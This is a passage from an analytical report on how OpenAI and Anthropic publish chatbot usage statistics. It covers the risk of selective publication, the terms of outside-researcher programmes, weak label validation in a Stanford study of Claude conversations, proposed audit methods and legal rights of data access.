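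The traffic data support two of the companies' broad claims. In Signals, the share of messages from the youngest adults has fallen and the share from the oldest has risen. The OECD.AI team found that people aged 35 and over went from 38% of chatbot visitors in February 2024 to 48% two years later. Since neither source depends on the other's records, the user base is almost certainly getting older. OpenAI's exact age shares are less certain, because they rely on the ages users declare.

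The second claim is that work makes up a larger share of Claude use than of ChatGPT use. Similarweb ranks other websites by how strongly their audience overlaps with each chatbot's. The top five for Claude include the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow, the note-taking service Notion and LinkedIn. The top five for ChatGPT are Google, YouTube, Instagram, Reddit and Facebook. This comparison uses no classifier or definition of work, so errors in either company's labels don't affect it. But it can't be used to tell whether work accounts for 30% or 40% of ChatGPT use, and it leaves out people who use the chatbots only through phone apps.

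## What companies disclose and how outsiders could audit it

Donated chats, surveys and web traffic can support a company's broad claims. But checking whether 32.2% of ChatGPT messages are about work requires records that only OpenAI has. OpenAI also chose the question, defined work and decided which other results not to publish.

### What companies want from their figures

People whose decisions affect the company read its usage figures. Employers are more likely to buy subscriptions to a tool that people use for work, and advertisers would pay more to reach people who ask a chatbot what to buy. A regulator, or a court hearing a case about a user's suicide, might want to know how many users had shown similar signs. These pressures can conflict, since a large share of work use makes a chatbot look useful to an employer but threatening to a trade union.

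OpenAI says it wants Signals to inform policy. It made the case for the data in a February white paper (OpenAI, 2026) labelled "Global affairs", the name of its department for dealing with governments. The paper suggests that if usage shows AI augmenting workers rather than replacing them, the focus should shift toward productivity and the quality of work. It gives no advice for what to do if usage shows AI replacing workers. Signals can't show which is happening, because a label such as "doing" describes a user's request, not its effect on anyone's job.

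### Selective publication and false figures

A company can mislead readers even if every number it publishes is accurate. Suppose its researchers finish 20 analyses, half of which make AI look good and half bad. If the company publishes all ten favourable results and two of the unfavourable ones, 83% of the published results are favourable. A company can also choose among definitions. The figure for health from the conversations in the Rutgers panel ranges from 5.5% to 22%, depending on the definition used.

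Companies can also shape how their findings are received by choosing which ones to emphasize. In a preview of its 2026 survey results, Anthropic highlighted that the people who use Claude in the most automated way are the most optimistic about their work. Much further down in the full report, Anthropic wrote that over a third of respondents put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60%. Anthropic disclosed both results, but a news story based on the preview would be much more cheerful than one based on the whole report.

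The most direct evidence of selective publication comes from a former employee. In December 2025, WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, had left that September. According to eWeek's summary of the story, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham had grown frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had also left.

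OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work and studies disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told employees that a company that releases AI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them.

Cunningham was in a good position to know. He had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, his new employer. But his message reached the public through unnamed sources, and the reported complaint was about which findings OpenAI would publish. It gives no reason to think any number in the ChatGPT study was wrong.

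The leaked document on life advice also shows that OpenAI calculates figures it doesn't publish, though any research team does the same. Both companies do publish some awkward findings. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Anthropic cut its estimate of productivity gains by a third. However, OpenAI released the suicide figure at a convenient moment, together with news that a new model handled such conversations better.

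There is no public evidence that either company has invented or altered a percentage. The close match between OpenAI's topic shares and those in donated chat histories makes a large fabrication very unlikely, but a small one would be almost impossible to notice. If OpenAI had added three points to the work share, no survey or collection of donated chats could have shown it. An honest error of that size seems more likely than a deliberate change, because a new model or sampling method could produce one.

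### What the companies release

The researchers Guo interviewed complain that companies release only the data they want others to see. Anka Reuel of the AI Observatory adds that no independent evidence confirms the companies' reports, and that people are making highly consequential decisions about AI based on very limited data. Reuel is right about the exact percentages, but data collected outside the companies supports some of the broad patterns.

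The companies can argue that the public would know much less without their reports, because nobody else holds the full logs. They also publish much of their method.

| | What outsiders can get | What stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Signals | Monthly shares, rankings of countries and US states, and the instructions and noise method from version 1.0 | Messages, monthly message totals and error rates for the current labels |
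| Anthropic Economic Index | Monthly totals for the API and for chat with Cowork, a list of output types, and stated limitations | Transcripts and the detailed data behind the hourly charts |

Anyone may reuse or adapt the Signals data, even commercially, if they credit OpenAI. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have already applied the published instructions to conversations from four countries without asking OpenAI's permission.

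Every value in the 16 data files that OpenAI released with version 1.0 is either a share or a rank. A rank doesn't show how far apart two countries are. The country ranked first might send 1% more messages per person than the second, or three times as many. Version 1.0 also included nine sets of figures on India that OpenAI showed only in charts.

Each topic's share of messages can't show by itself whether people send fewer technical messages than in 2024 or just more of everything else. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the total number of messages each month as an index that starts at 100, which would reveal nothing about any user.

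Anthropic's monthly totals are too coarse for outsiders to check its daily findings, such as the April spike in tax questions.

Academic co-authors add some credibility, but an author list is weak evidence that an outsider checked a particular release. Chatterji and colleagues suggest a citation for version 3.0 of Signals that lists nine people, including David Deming of Harvard; Cunningham, who had left OpenAI 13 months before the release; and Zoe Hitzig, who is also an author of Anthropic's June 2026 report. The list probably credits everyone who helped build the series, and it doesn't show who had access to the September 2026 messages.

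### Stanford's questions on Claude's logs

Outsiders have more influence when they choose what to ask. Shao, Zhao and colleagues studied 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai's Free, Pro and Max plans from 25 April to 9 May 2026 for *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). All five authors are at Stanford University, and a Stanford grant paid for the work. They describe the research as independent and the conclusions as solely their own.

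The researchers wrote 15 of the 17 questions that Claude answered about each conversation, with some help from Anthropic in refining them. Anthropic's staff then ran Clio and gave the researchers 891 clusters, each with its size, a description, and a breakdown of the answers to the other questions. The researchers couldn't read any of the Claude conversations.

Some results are unflattering to Claude. About half the conversations contained friction, which the researchers define as anything that slows a user's progress. Claude was the source in 39% of these cases, and in another 42% an unclear request and a misreading by Claude made each other worse. But the researchers rated 72% of conversations as led by the human, with Claude assisting, a reassuring finding for a company accused of replacing workers.

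Two of the headline percentages cover only part of the sample.

| Finding | As reported | As a share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude actively teaches | 67% of those in which the user was trying to learn | 47% |
| The task has serious consequences | 56% of those with a task that could be assessed | About 37% |

The abstract gives the first figure as 67% "of conversations", so a reader could easily think that Claude teaches in two-thirds of all its chats. Outside authors, like companies, can make a number sound larger than it is.

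The researchers also did little to test the labels. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations and compared their answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until they matched on all ten. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The researchers had already used these conversations to fix the instructions, so the score is very weak evidence of accuracy on others.

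A second test, on 10,000 WildChat conversations, measured how evenly the model spread its answers over the $K$ possible labels:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of conversations with label $i$. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Four of the main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80, so the model used several labels, but a model that picked labels at random would score close to 1. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't validate any labels against the Claude conversations themselves.

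Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies before sharing the data. These were less than 5% of the total, but that could be as many as 13,000 conversations. The researchers found that hostile intent by the user caused only 0.6% of friction, or about 750 conversations. If a tenth of the removed conversations also had friction caused by hostile intent, the true number could be more than twice as high. The removal hardly affects the 72% figure, but it makes the data a poor source on misuse.

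In their account of the collaboration, the researchers don't mention Anthropic having a right to veto the paper. But a company that runs the analysis doesn't need one, because it can decline to run a question or withhold the answers, as Anthropic did with one Oxford researcher's question in its 2026 pilot. That may have been the right decision, but the researcher had no way to check it.

### OpenAI's terms for outside researchers

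OpenAI's programme gives researchers more money and puts more conditions on publication. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced the Economic Research Exchange, which supports outside studies of AI's economic effects. Each project receives $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, or $70,000 over six months. Researchers analyse approved usage data themselves under a non-disclosure agreement, which gives them more access than Anthropic offered the Stanford team. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) rules out sharing conversation data "under any circumstances".

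OpenAI promises researchers independence in how they design and analyse their studies, but they must share intermediate findings with the company and publish through an agreed "review path". According to OpenAI, the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly specific, but "appropriate context" could require only an added sentence about sample size or lead to months of argument over an embarrassing result. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if the two sides disagree, although the contracts might cover this.

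OpenAI also influences the choice of questions, because it ranks proposals partly by their relevance to its team's priorities. Those priorities include uncomfortable subjects, such as which jobs AI is displacing and who isn't benefiting from it. A researcher who hopes for a second project may still hesitate to publish something hostile, even if nobody at OpenAI objects.

The terms would be easier to trust if OpenAI gave itself a fixed period, such as 30 days, to correct facts and remove private details, after which researchers could publish whatever they liked. OpenAI has usefully named the first participants, 19 researchers on 14 projects, so outsiders can ask what happened to any project that never produces a paper. It is too early to judge the programme by its results, because the shortest projects should take two to six months from August 2026.

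### What different checks would verify

Neither programme lets an outsider test whether a published percentage is right. Several other checks could, though each would verify a different part of the process.

| Check | What it could verify | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company's classifier on public conversations | Whether the model and instructions label those texts correctly | Whether the company's own logs are similar |
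| Publishing error rates | How much the labels distort a percentage | Whether the company measured the errors properly |
| Letting outsiders set the questions | Whether the company had avoided a subject | Whether the sample and the labels are sound |
| Supervised access to logs | Whether the labels fit real conversations | Whether the company supplied all the relevant logs |
| An auditor re-running the pipeline | The sampling, exclusions and arithmetic | Whether the labels and definitions make sense |

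The first check is the easiest and could begin immediately. OpenAI could run each new version of its classifiers on the same 10,000 WildChat messages and publish every label. Those messages are already public, so this would expose no ChatGPT user. Outsiders could add their own labels, calculate error rates for each language without relying on OpenAI's figures, and see whether a new model labels the messages differently from the old one. WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's, so the results would be more useful for detecting changes between versions than for correcting the work share.

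Supervised access would solve that problem. National statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse tax and census records in secure rooms, where staff check the results before releasing them. In a similar room at OpenAI, two researchers could each label the same 1,000 messages in a little over eight hours, at 30 seconds a message. The main obstacle is privacy, since few ChatGPT users expect a stranger to read their questions. OpenAI could ask users for permission and include only those who agree, but those users might discuss different things from everyone else.

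An auditor could re-run the pipeline without reading any messages. Re-running the code on OpenAI's stored sample would catch arithmetic mistakes but not a badly drawn sample, so the auditor should also draw a new one. For a work share of 32.2%, a random sample of 10,000 messages has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. An audit of that size would have a 99% chance of detecting a two-point error in the published figure, but only about a 57% chance of detecting a one-point error. With 100,000 messages, it would almost certainly detect either.

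The audit would have to happen soon after the month it covers, before many people delete their accounts and drop out of the pool. The auditor would also need the same version of the classifier.

Auditors would still rely on OpenAI for the pool of messages. To test whether it is complete, they could send messages from ordinary-looking accounts during the month and later check whether each one is in the pool. If 1% of eligible messages were missing at random, 300 test messages would give them about a 95% chance of detecting the loss. If the company were dropping only messages about suicide, they would need about 300 test messages on that subject to have the same chance of detecting a 1% loss among them. A few hundred test messages among billions would not affect the published figures.

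None of this would reveal a figure that the company had calculated and kept to itself. That would require a public register where the company lists each planned analysis before seeing the result and later records whether it published that result. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. The register could cover the regular series and the large studies, though not every quick calculation by an employee.

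If a company would agree to only one check, the labels on public messages would probably be the best choice, because they require few resources and address the largest known gap in OpenAI's documentation. An audit makes more sense for the few figures that affect important decisions, such as the share of users at risk of suicide. But re-running a classifier that produces many false positives would reproduce them all, so for rare categories people would also have to read some of the flagged conversations.

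### Legal rights of access

These checks mostly depend on the company's consent. The Digital Services Act, the main European law that could change this, lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. This applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's size alone therefore doesn't give researchers a right to its data. If the Commission designated only ChatGPT's web search, researchers might not get access to data on ordinary conversations.

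Even for a designated service, the research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health, elections or the wellbeing of minors. Researchers would have a good case for studying how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent, but probably not for checking whether writing makes up 21% or 25% of messages. The law also lets companies object to requests that would endanger security or trade secrets, so researchers would be more likely to get totals or supervised access than a copy of the logs.

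American state laws on the most advanced AI models deal mainly with catastrophic risks and the procedures for preventing them. An auditor working under such a law might examine the error rates of the classifier a company uses to detect attempts to build a biological weapon, but would have little reason to check the company's figure for the share of messages about work. A legislature that wanted reliable usage figures would have to require an audit of those figures and specify whether the auditor may draw a new sample and read any of the messages.
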